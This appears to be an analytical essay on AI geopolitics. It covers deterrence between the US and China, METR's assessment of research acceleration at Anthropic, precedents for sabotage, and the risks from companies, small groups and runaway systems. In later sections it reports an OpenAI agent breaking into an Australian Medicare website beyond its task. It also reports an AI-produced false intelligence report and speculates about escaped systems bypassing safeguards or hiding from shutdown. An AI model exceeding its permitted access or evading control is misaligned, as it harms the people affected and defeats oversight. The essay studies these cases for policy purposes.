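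This is a good answer to doubts about where the line is, but not to doubts about whether anyone would see a rival cross it. The American threat to respond to a destructive cyberattack can be vague because a failure of the power grid would be obvious to everyone. An intelligence recursion is easier to define but could begin without any visible change to the building where it happened. Rival governments also have no equivalent of the courts that apply vague laws, which hear evidence and publish their decisions so that people gradually learn what counts as reasonable.

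Hendrycks and Khoja rely on spies for evidence of a rival's progress until states can develop better verification. Arnold warns that spying could make the rivalry worse, because a spy who can judge how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal the research. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some spying on each other's nuclear forces. But a satellite photograph of a missile silo did little to help anyone build a missile, whereas a detailed account of how an AI company trains its models could help a rival catch up.

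### What METR had to see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much a spy would have to find to judge a rival's AI progress. Anthropic had invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data on unreleased models, training and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees.

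METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace under different analyses of the benchmarks and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

METR's overall range, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, would leave a rival government very unsure of its position. If the rival kept working at the old pace for a year, Anthropic would gain less than four months on it at the low end of the range and two years at the high end.

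An outsider would have had even less evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one sudden jump and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models rule that reading out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in four benchmark measures. It could not determine a precise growth rate, and one measure showed no acceleration.

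Public statements were a poor substitute. Most details about AI and its risks have come from AI companies, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less certain. It gave a central estimate just short of a doubling and described a higher figure as plausible.

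METR's public report also lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted confidential information from the report "that could accelerate other AI developers". This makes the problem Arnold raises with spying more serious, because some of the best evidence of a company's progress would also help its rivals make progress. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold such evidence, and a government worried about losing its lead would also have reason to withhold it.

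Even an allied country's parliament has not obtained METR's full report on Anthropic. When a House of Commons committee asked for it, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused, and she accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), then asked in a letter with the same title for a confidential copy by 11 December. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had already listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap in British regulation. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before companies deploy them, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), but testing a finished model does not show how quickly the next one is coming.

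A successful spy could get more than Parliament has, but stolen documents might not settle the matter. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. Recruiting an employee might not settle it either. In May, METR (2026) had judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

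The assessment also gives some support to Abecassis's doubts about red lines. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If an invited reviewer with private documents cannot be sure whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a hostile government will find it even harder to tell.

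The acceleration also came before full automation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. AI might therefore speed up a developer's work considerably without the developer crossing the line Hendrycks and Khoja propose, which is the gradual approach Abecassis warned about.

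METR's work counts against the most pessimistic view, because a small team reached a useful conclusion in under three months. But the team had the company's cooperation, so the work is better evidence for agreed inspections than for espionage.

### Would faster progress be safer?

If governments cannot see each other's progress clearly, it may be better to shorten the time they spend guessing. Sarah Kreps favours speed for this reason in her chapter of the September 2025 collection she wrote with colleagues. She sees the uncertain years before AGI as the main danger. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when she says deep uncertainty led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

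Kreps hopes that AGI would reduce this uncertainty. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to both economies. If they tested these simulations with shared methods, they might at least make similar forecasts of how a crisis would unfold.

Her argument assumes "a moderate level of transparency". Governments and competing companies could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of a model's abilities, but not necessarily its full design or training data. She suggests that tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use could help.

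Anthropic's case fits that assumption only partly, because the clearest evidence of acceleration came from models it had not released. Delays in releasing models matter more when progress is faster. If a company keeps its best model private for six months, outsiders are six months behind. If progress doubles in speed, the same delay hides as much change as a year did before. Companies would have to halve the delay to keep rivals as well informed as before.

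Moving faster could also make each year more dangerous. Suppose the uncertain period would last twenty years, with a 1% chance each year of a war caused by misjudgement. The total risk would be about 18%. Cutting the period to ten years would reduce it to just under 10%, which is the benefit Kreps has in mind. But if moving faster doubled the annual risk to 2%, the total would again be about 18%.

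Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as METR's findings suggest it may be, faster progress would shorten the dangerous period by fewer years and leave governments less time to arrange the transparency her argument depends on. She also mainly compares fast, visible progress with slow, hidden progress. Most of the benefits she describes before AGI arrives come from visibility, so slow, visible progress might be safer than either.

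The end of the missile gap is a mixed precedent for her view. Better intelligence corrected the mistaken American fear of having fallen behind. But in October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year. Clearer information can calm a state that has overestimated its rival, but it may make a state that is behind more desperate.

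MAIM would make the transparency Kreps wants harder to achieve. Openness helps a state whose project is harmless, but a state that is progressing quickly could give its rivals a reason to attack by revealing its progress. If Chinese leaders were looking for signs of an intelligence recursion, METR's report would be an obvious place to look. An American company that expected such a report to provoke sabotage might redact more of it, or not invite METR at all.

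## Would states really attack each other's AI projects?

In Root's single-round model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Several times since the early 1960s, governments have faced a comparable choice because a rival seemed to be building nuclear weapons and an attack might have stopped it. Some attacked, but only when the target had no nuclear weapons of its own.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

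The first serious case was China's nuclear program. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop the Chinese bomb, or at least accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The following April, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify serious political damage or high military risks. In September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

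The table compares this case with six later ones.

| Target | What the rival did | How the target could hit back | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack but held back | Conventional war in Asia | None |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack but held back | A few nuclear weapons and a huge army | None |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Very little, because it was already at war with Iran | Disputed |
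| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered an attack but negotiated | Artillery within range of Seoul | About eight years for plutonium production, through the agreement |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Conventional missiles, which it did not use | Apparently permanent |
| Iran, about 2009–10 | The Stuxnet worm wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges | Cyberattacks | Estimates run from almost none to about two years |
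| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Conventional missiles | American estimates ran from a few months to two years |

These cases fit the earlier rule that sabotage is less worthwhile when retaliation would do more harm. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, the analyst Ali Wyne suspected that President Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites because he felt he could and because the target was weak. But fear of retaliation isn't the only reason for restraint. American officials held back in 1964 partly because they did not expect a Chinese bomb to change very much. Seven well-known cases are also far too few to estimate a probability from.

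An attack on AI projects inside the United States or China would differ from every attack in the table because the victim would already have nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says that being inside a large country gives data centres some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks, but that defence planners will still have to think about sabotage, cyberattacks and missiles if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen huge sites.

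Nuclear weapons offer less protection once a war has started. Iraq said it had aimed missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller writes that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, even if neither had worried about AGI.

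In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, a small-scale precedent for attacks on AI projects. Amazon is American, but the data centres were in countries without nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from the attack about whether anyone would bomb a data centre in Virginia. It does suggest that American computing sites abroad are more exposed than those at home, which matters because developers are building very large data centres in the Gulf.

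### What the attacks achieved

Covert sabotage is the best precedent for the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. Most experts hold the United States and Israel responsible, though neither government has officially admitted to it. But Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Iranian hackers later attacked American banks and a Saudi oil company, possibly in revenge.

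A state may respond to an attack by trying harder in secret. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it held any fuel, but Iraq then put much more money and many more people into a secret effort to enrich uranium, which ended only when international inspectors dismantled it after the Gulf War. Historians disagree about how serious Iraq's weapons plans had been before the attack, so Israel may have delayed a bomb or helped to create the programme it feared. Israel's attack on Syria's reactor had a better result for Israel, since there is no sign that Syria ever rebuilt it.

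An attack on AI projects could have an effect like the one in Iraq. Bombs would destroy chips and buildings, but the researchers would still know how they trained their models, and copies of the models would probably exist elsewhere. If China attacked American data centres, the US government might take over the leading companies, move their work to secret sites and give it a military budget. An attack could easily start a state-led race, which neither country seems to be running yet.

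The nuclear record may also understate the temptation to attack. A Chinese bomb left the American nuclear deterrent intact, so American leaders could live with it. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to defeat its deterrent has much more to lose by waiting. Both the feared loss and the damage from retaliation would be greater than in most of the nuclear cases, and the historical record cannot show which would matter more to a frightened leader.

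### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume that AI continues to progress rapidly towards AGI and examine how that would affect the politics of war. They set out the variables that make preventive war more or less attractive, apply them to AGI, and work through three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting it. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions and extends the second conclusion to preventive attacks in general.

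The second conclusion is awkward for MAIM, which predicts that the state that is behind will attack. One possible explanation is that a state with AGI could be surer of both the threat and its own strength. With the invented values used earlier, a state that was 34% sure a rival's project would lead to its defeat could expect sabotage to save it 17, less than the 20 it expected to lose through retaliation. Now suppose a state already has AGI and is 90% sure that its rival will soon have it too. It puts the loss at only 40, since it would fall from dominance to equality, but thinks its AI gives an attack an 80% chance of working. It would expect an attack to save it about 29, more than the 20 lost through retaliation, so it would attack.

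If the expected loss from retaliation were 50 instead of 20, neither state would attack. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely overall, and it means the outcome again depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American atomic monopoly, which is also mildly reassuring.

Burdette and Mueller took a similar view with two colleagues in "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July 2025. In his chapter, Mueller explains that a list of dangers is not a forecast of war, because AI would have to give leaders a new motive to use force and deterrence would then have to fail. He points out that rival states have always had many reasons to dislike each other but have rarely gone to war, particularly since 1945.

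Mueller is less confident about small attacks. Leaders can see that a war between great powers would be ruinous, but secret sabotage may look safe and easy. If sabotage has almost no downside, it may be worth trying even when it will probably fail, so making AI projects harder to damage may not be enough to discourage it. He advises governments not to try secret attacks on a serious rival unless they are ready for the rival to find out. War could be unlikely even with a good deal of sabotage, though each act of sabotage carries some risk of leading to war.

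### What leaders believe

Mueller argued that the risk of attack depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. He did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought it would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces, but he considered this timeline less important for deterrence than leaders' expectations. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI was about to make their nuclear forces useless, they might attack even if they were wrong. Fearon's arguments about decoys and submarines therefore help to keep the peace only if leaders find them convincing.

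Desperate governments can also choose a war they will probably lose. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which attacked a much stronger United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel the same way.

He therefore advises a state leading the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival is insecure. This advice is hard for the United States to follow. Government statements are a fairly small part of the American discussion of AGI, and companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to promise astonishing results. American officials do not always try to calm expectations either. Trump, for example, has claimed that whoever wins AI "wins."

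In his newsletter Import AI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considers whether the AI race will make war more likely and answers, "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. They can explain how much AI might change the world, which may frighten leaders into attacking, or they can mostly stay quiet and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives.

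Staying quiet is probably the worse choice. Leaders who had heard little about AGI might learn of its importance in the middle of a crisis, from an intelligence report they had no time to check. They would still hear the companies' advertising. Advisers can reduce the danger without hiding anything if they are as specific about AGI's limits as about its powers, for example by explaining how long it takes to turn a design into a working weapon.

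### Does China want to stop American AGI?

An attack by China would also require Chinese leaders to care a great deal about who gets AGI first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looks at the Chinese evidence in four ways and finds "a messy and still-developing mix". AGI is moving up the government's list of AI priorities, but it is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it may never be.

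Panellists at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also warned against treating the competition as a symmetrical race. American companies often stress breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. This should make China less likely to see an American breakthrough as an immediate disaster. But the panellists thought that this difference, combined with secrecy and the growing military use of AI, could also lead each country to misread the other.

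Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copying the results and putting them to use more effectively. Bombing American data centres would then destroy the research China hoped to copy, so China would prioritise spying instead. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI system built by a private company. If so, they would see American dominance as less likely, but might also see an accident as more likely.

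The fast-follower strategy works only while China can copy American models and catch up in time. It is therefore a reason to expect restraint now, but a much weaker reason to expect it once a decisive advantage seems close.

Public statements can support either reading. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, describes a 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, and interprets it as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. But a country can want to write the rules for AI and sell its systems around the world without trying to reach superintelligence first. The speech is good evidence of China's ambition, but much weaker evidence that China would attack American projects to achieve it.

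### Stokes's report and its headlines

Americans have more openly discussed attacking Chinese projects. *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, assumes, without predicting, that AGI exists or is about to, and asks how the United States and China would behave. Stokes considers four situations: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, or both have it. He warns that these may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI appears.

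Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. He considers possible effects including faster economic growth, new military capabilities, control over information, loss of control of the AI, and political upheaval at home.

None of the report's nine recommendations calls for an attack. The closest is that the United States should run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and allies, find better ways to track progress towards AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

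The body of the report goes further and lists military strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI among the possible measures. Stokes also considers striking before China has developed AGI, but he calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* on the French site Developpez.com. In a passage quoted by Wilkins, Stokes writes that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins applies the passage to a United States that has fallen behind, but the same reasoning would apply equally well to China if it fell behind.

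The headlines left out Stokes's caveats. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributes that instruction to a "Former Obama Admin Official". Wilkins came closer to Stokes's view by writing in his headline that it was time to "consider" strikes, but he joked in the article that Stokes wanted to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". CNAS (2026) promoted the report in September as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries.

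The Chinese news site Guancha ran the story under the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres". Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. It quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who warned that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers and called it extremely reckless to bomb data centres over how China might later use them.

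The coverage had some basis. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This goes further than a scenario exercise, because an agency that knows what evidence would justify an attack can start looking for it, but it is still far from recommending an attack. Stokes has also argued for restraint. In May, Stokes and Remler (2026) urged Trump to hold talks with China on military AI. They argued that successful talks would lower the risk of a superpower conflict, and that if China walked away, Washington would at least look responsible.

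### Does planning for strikes deter or alarm?

Armed forces routinely plan for wars their governments do not want, and a planning exercise might make an attack less likely. Officials would have to work out which buildings to hit, which weapons to use, how long the attack would delay the project and how China might respond. If they found that the delay would be short and the risk of a general war high, they would be better prepared to resist a hasty proposal to attack during a crisis. The exercise could prepare officials in this way even if it were secret, but it could deter other states only if they knew about it.

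A public debate about such attacks might deter China, but it might also alarm Chinese leaders. The best precedent is the Soviet threats of 1969. That summer, a few months after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow seriously intended to attack. China agreed to border talks, so the threat may have worked. But Chinese leaders also feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they left Beijing and put their forces on alert, including their small nuclear missile force.

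If China's main aim is to spread AI through its industries, an American threat over AGI would be meant to deter a bid for dominance that China is not yet making. Chinese officials would also learn from the threat that Americans consider AGI important enough to risk a nuclear war over. Mueller advises against sending this kind of message, which could persuade them to take AGI more seriously, hide their projects or prepare similar attacks. For now, I think public talk of strikes is more likely to alarm China than to deter it. That could change if China were clearly making a bid for superintelligence and knew what it could do to avoid an attack.

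### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China are preparing for conflict while talking to each other. In July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two congressional committees played the American government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and on records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. The scenario was set in the summer of 2027. CSIS wanted to find ways to strengthen American cyber defences. Chinese planners could interpret such an exercise as defensive or as practice for a wider conflict, which is a small example of the security dilemma.

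According to Guancha, China's position is that AI should serve people, humans must keep control of its military uses, and technological competition is no reason for war. Those principles would rule out an attack on American data centres, but China would give up little by declaring them, and they don't cover spying.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Stokes did not expect a breakthrough from the AI governance talks planned for Washington that September, and said the best case was that both sides would find them "constructive". Even a modest channel could be useful in the situation most likely to cause trouble, when a data centre fails and nobody knows whether the cause was a fault, a criminal or a foreign government. The victim could ask the suspected government before retaliating. It would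 have little reason to believe a denial, but the exchange would give its engineers more time to find the cause.

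## What does a two-state model of deterrence leave out?

Cold War deterrence theory was mainly about two governments. Each owned its weapons, knew roughly what they would do, and had cities the other could threaten. But private companies build the most advanced AI, and their systems sometimes break into computer networks nobody told them to enter. Small groups can also use many of these AI systems, and accidents from the rivalry can harm countries outside it.

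### Companies as strategic actors

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Gibbons compares this authority with the power of people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who can release a model that might eventually harm millions. She finds the nuclear comparison helpful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

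Gibbons also points out that the harm from a released model comes later, when people misuse it. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

A more important difference for deterrence is that a president with sole authority is the person a rival wants to frighten, while a company head answers to investors, customers and courts. If China threatened to retaliate over an American AI project, the threat would work only if American officials took it seriously and could make the company stop.

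Models of a race between two states usually treat each country as making a single choice. Suppose that four American companies could each make a bid for superintelligence, and that each is 90% likely to hold back. If they decide independently, the chance that all four hold back is about 66%. In practice they watch one another, so one company's decision to go ahead would probably lead the others to follow. A government that wanted to promise restraint would need rules that bound all of them.

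It is unclear how easily Washington could impose such rules. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three senior Democratic senators accused the Pentagon of harassing a leading AI company that was reluctant to let the military use its products in fully autonomous lethal operations. The accusation comes from the administration's opponents, but it suggests that an AI company can resist the armed forces over how they use its technology, whereas a missile manufacturer has little say after delivery.

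Foreign governments have also begun to deal directly with company heads. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman he was disappointed by the company's slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how AI developers and governments should disclose and respond to such incidents. During the Cold War, governments negotiated such arrangements with each other.

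Gibbons thinks analysts have also paid too little attention to the differences between nuclear and AI safety, and to what the Manhattan Project comparison implies. Nuclear weapons safety is largely about preventing accidental or unauthorized explosions. AI developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and a model can cause harm while working as designed if someone misuses it. Unlike a warhead, a model may also act in ways that bypass its own safeguards.

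The US government owned the bombs that the Manhattan Project built and decided when to use them. A state-run AI project would restore that kind of government control and make the United States behave more like the single player in a two-state model. But Gibbons wants to give the government more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, whereas a new Manhattan Project would aim to finish as soon as possible.

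### AI systems that act without orders

A threat can influence a government's decision, but it cannot stop an AI system that the government does not control. At most, it can make the government more careful beforehand.

Suppose a government uses AI agents that might launch a serious cyberattack on a rival without orders. The chance is 5% a year with ordinary precautions and 2% with expensive ones. The rival's threat to retaliate may persuade the government to pay for the expensive precautions, but doubling the threat would not lower the remaining 2%. At that rate, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years is about 18%. If an attack happened, the rival would have to either punish a government that had taken every precaution or fail to carry out its threat.

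Threatening the AI system itself is unlikely to work much better. Schelling's theory requires a target that cares about the threatened harm and believes it can avoid that harm by complying. Nobody knows what a system that had escaped its developers would be trying to achieve, and a threat to shut it down might only make it hide.

A government that fears losing control of its own AGI project has a reason to stop, even if no rival could detect the project or punish it. This restraint avoids many of MAIM's problems with credibility and attribution because it doesn't depend on a threat.

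However, each government has to fear its own system as well as its rival's. In the earlier table of race payoffs, racing alone was better than mutual restraint until the chance of disaster passed 30%. Suppose both governments put that chance at 10% for their own project and 40% for the other's. Each then values racing alone at 8 and mutual restraint at 4. So both race, and each thinks the other is reckless. Fear of the other's project also gives each a reason to sabotage it.

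Evidence of failures at American companies may help correct this overconfidence. Biddle notes in The Intercept that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal testing. American officials cannot easily blame those failures on Chinese carelessness.

The agreements that shared fear has produced so far have required little sacrifice. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that this was easy to agree on because neither leader would have considered allowing it. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the two countries would give up something they wanted, such as a faster route to AGI.

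### The Medicare breach

The breach in Australia shows how a government could mistake an accident for an attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

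OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept any access. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. Hollingworth reports that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

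OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. It did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and used an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff found the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email and three months after the breach happened.

Nothing in Information Age's timeline suggests that Australian officials had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI told them, so they had no chance to mistake it for an attack. If they had noticed it in June, they would have seen an intruder fail to get into one health agency, then get into another without a password and leave a test file behind, much as a foreign spy might. If they had asked the US government, its officials could have honestly denied any involvement. OpenAI might have done the same, since it may not have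 known about the breach for nearly eight weeks. A hotline between governments is useful only if the people answering it know what their own country's systems have done.

The breach was fairly easy to resolve because Australia is an American ally and the website was about health statistics. If an agent broke into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials would have much less reason to believe it was an accident.

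Such accidents could also make deliberate sabotage more tempting, because an attacker could blame a runaway agent and might escape retaliation.

News of OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website came out on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington in September. Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without a political decision. People have long been able to do this. Soviet officers, for example, shot down an American plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. But those officers decided to fire, whereas nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided to break into the website.

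### What is known about the Chinese ship

The near-interception of a Chinese ship in spring 2026 is a different kind of case, and the evidence for it is weaker. CNN first reported it in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), and the other accounts rely on that article.

During the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and mistook the cargo for nuclear weapons parts. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, which made it look more reliable than it was. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined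 the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was actually carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify where the ship was going. The three senators have asked for an investigation, but they cited press reports, and IANS notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. Several outlets have published the story, but all rely on the same four sources. The claim that the false report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

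If CNN's account is right, the AI system had not escaped human control. Biddle stresses that people were directly supervising it. The incident is more like the faulty warning systems in Schelling's theory than the Medicare breach. Officials checked the evidence and stood down, as they did in the American false alarm of 1979, but in 1979 they had independent sensors and a set procedure. According to CNN, the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-produced information.

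The incident also shows the limits of the Biden-Xi agreement. A government can keep people in charge of every decision to use force and still act on a machine's mistake, particularly if the mistake is presented in a familiar format.

### Small groups

Retaliation requires a known target, but a terrorist group may have no territory to strike, and its members may be willing to die. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this limitation, which is why they combine MAIM with measures to keep dangerous AI away from such groups.

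The number of possible attackers matters as much as their motives. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 0.1% chance of launching a major attack in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 0.9%. If a thousand small groups could do comparable harm, and each was just as unlikely to attack, the chance would be about 63%. Deterrence that works well enough for a few governments could fail badly if many more people had the means to attack.

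Governments have kept the number of possible nuclear attackers low by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no equivalent ingredient. The nearest is advanced chips, and a few companies, including TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, dominate their supply chain. But smugglers already get controlled chips into China, and Horowitz and Kahn think Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. People can also copy a trained model as often as they like.

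Their argument is stronger for terrorism than for a race between states. A bid for superintelligence would probably need a very large number of the best chips, so controlling those chips could slow a government down, but a small group might need only a slightly older model that anyone can download. Horowitz and Kahn are less worried about this than many people. They say it is still uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people real help with weapons of mass destruction, and that other things, such as having more physics PhDs, can make it easier for countries to acquire such weapons.

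AI can already help people gather military intelligence. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked actor who had used its Claude models to track American naval forces and research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. Nobody could have gained similar access to an American nuclear warhead to use against the US Navy. Here, an American company supplied the tool and also discovered and stopped its misuse.

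Governments can sometimes deter attackers indirectly by threatening whoever supplies them. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President Bush warned that the United States would hold the country fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to others. A similar threat would be much harder to apply to AI. Investigators might never learn which model had helped an attacker, and the company that published it might have had no idea who the attacker was. Deterrence by denial is more useful here because it does not require knowing whom to punish. For example, governments can make power grids harder to hack and have companies check DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

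A small group might also start a war between larger powers. Cold War strategists called this catalytic war. Under MAIM, the United States and China would expect deniable sabotage from each other, so if extremists wrecked an American data centre, many officials would probably suspect China first.

### Countries outside the rivalry

A stable balance between the United States and China could still be bad for everyone else. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) warn in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that the European Union may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI systems and becoming economically and strategically marginalised. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its AI companies are six to twelve months behind the leaders.

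Cold War allies had similar worries. France built its own nuclear weapons partly because its leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Today a middle power would find it hard to build its own frontier AI industry because it has so small a share of the world's computing power. Hosting American data centres may also expose it to the risks of the rivalry, as the Gulf states learned when Iran bombed Amazon's.

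These countries do have some influence. ASML makes machines that TSMC needs to make the most advanced chips, so the United States and China would find it hard to control the chip supply without Dutch and Taiwanese help. But Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main levers give it limited influence.

A lasting two-state agreement would also need other countries' cooperation. If the United States and China both paused, a European company that kept its previous pace would reach their level in six to twelve months. It might struggle to go much further without more chips, but the two countries would be taking a risk by ignoring it.

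Deterrence was of little use to Australia after the Medicare breach because Australia was not going to threaten the United States. Albanese instead raised the breach with Altman and in a speech at the United Nations. It also strengthened his government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

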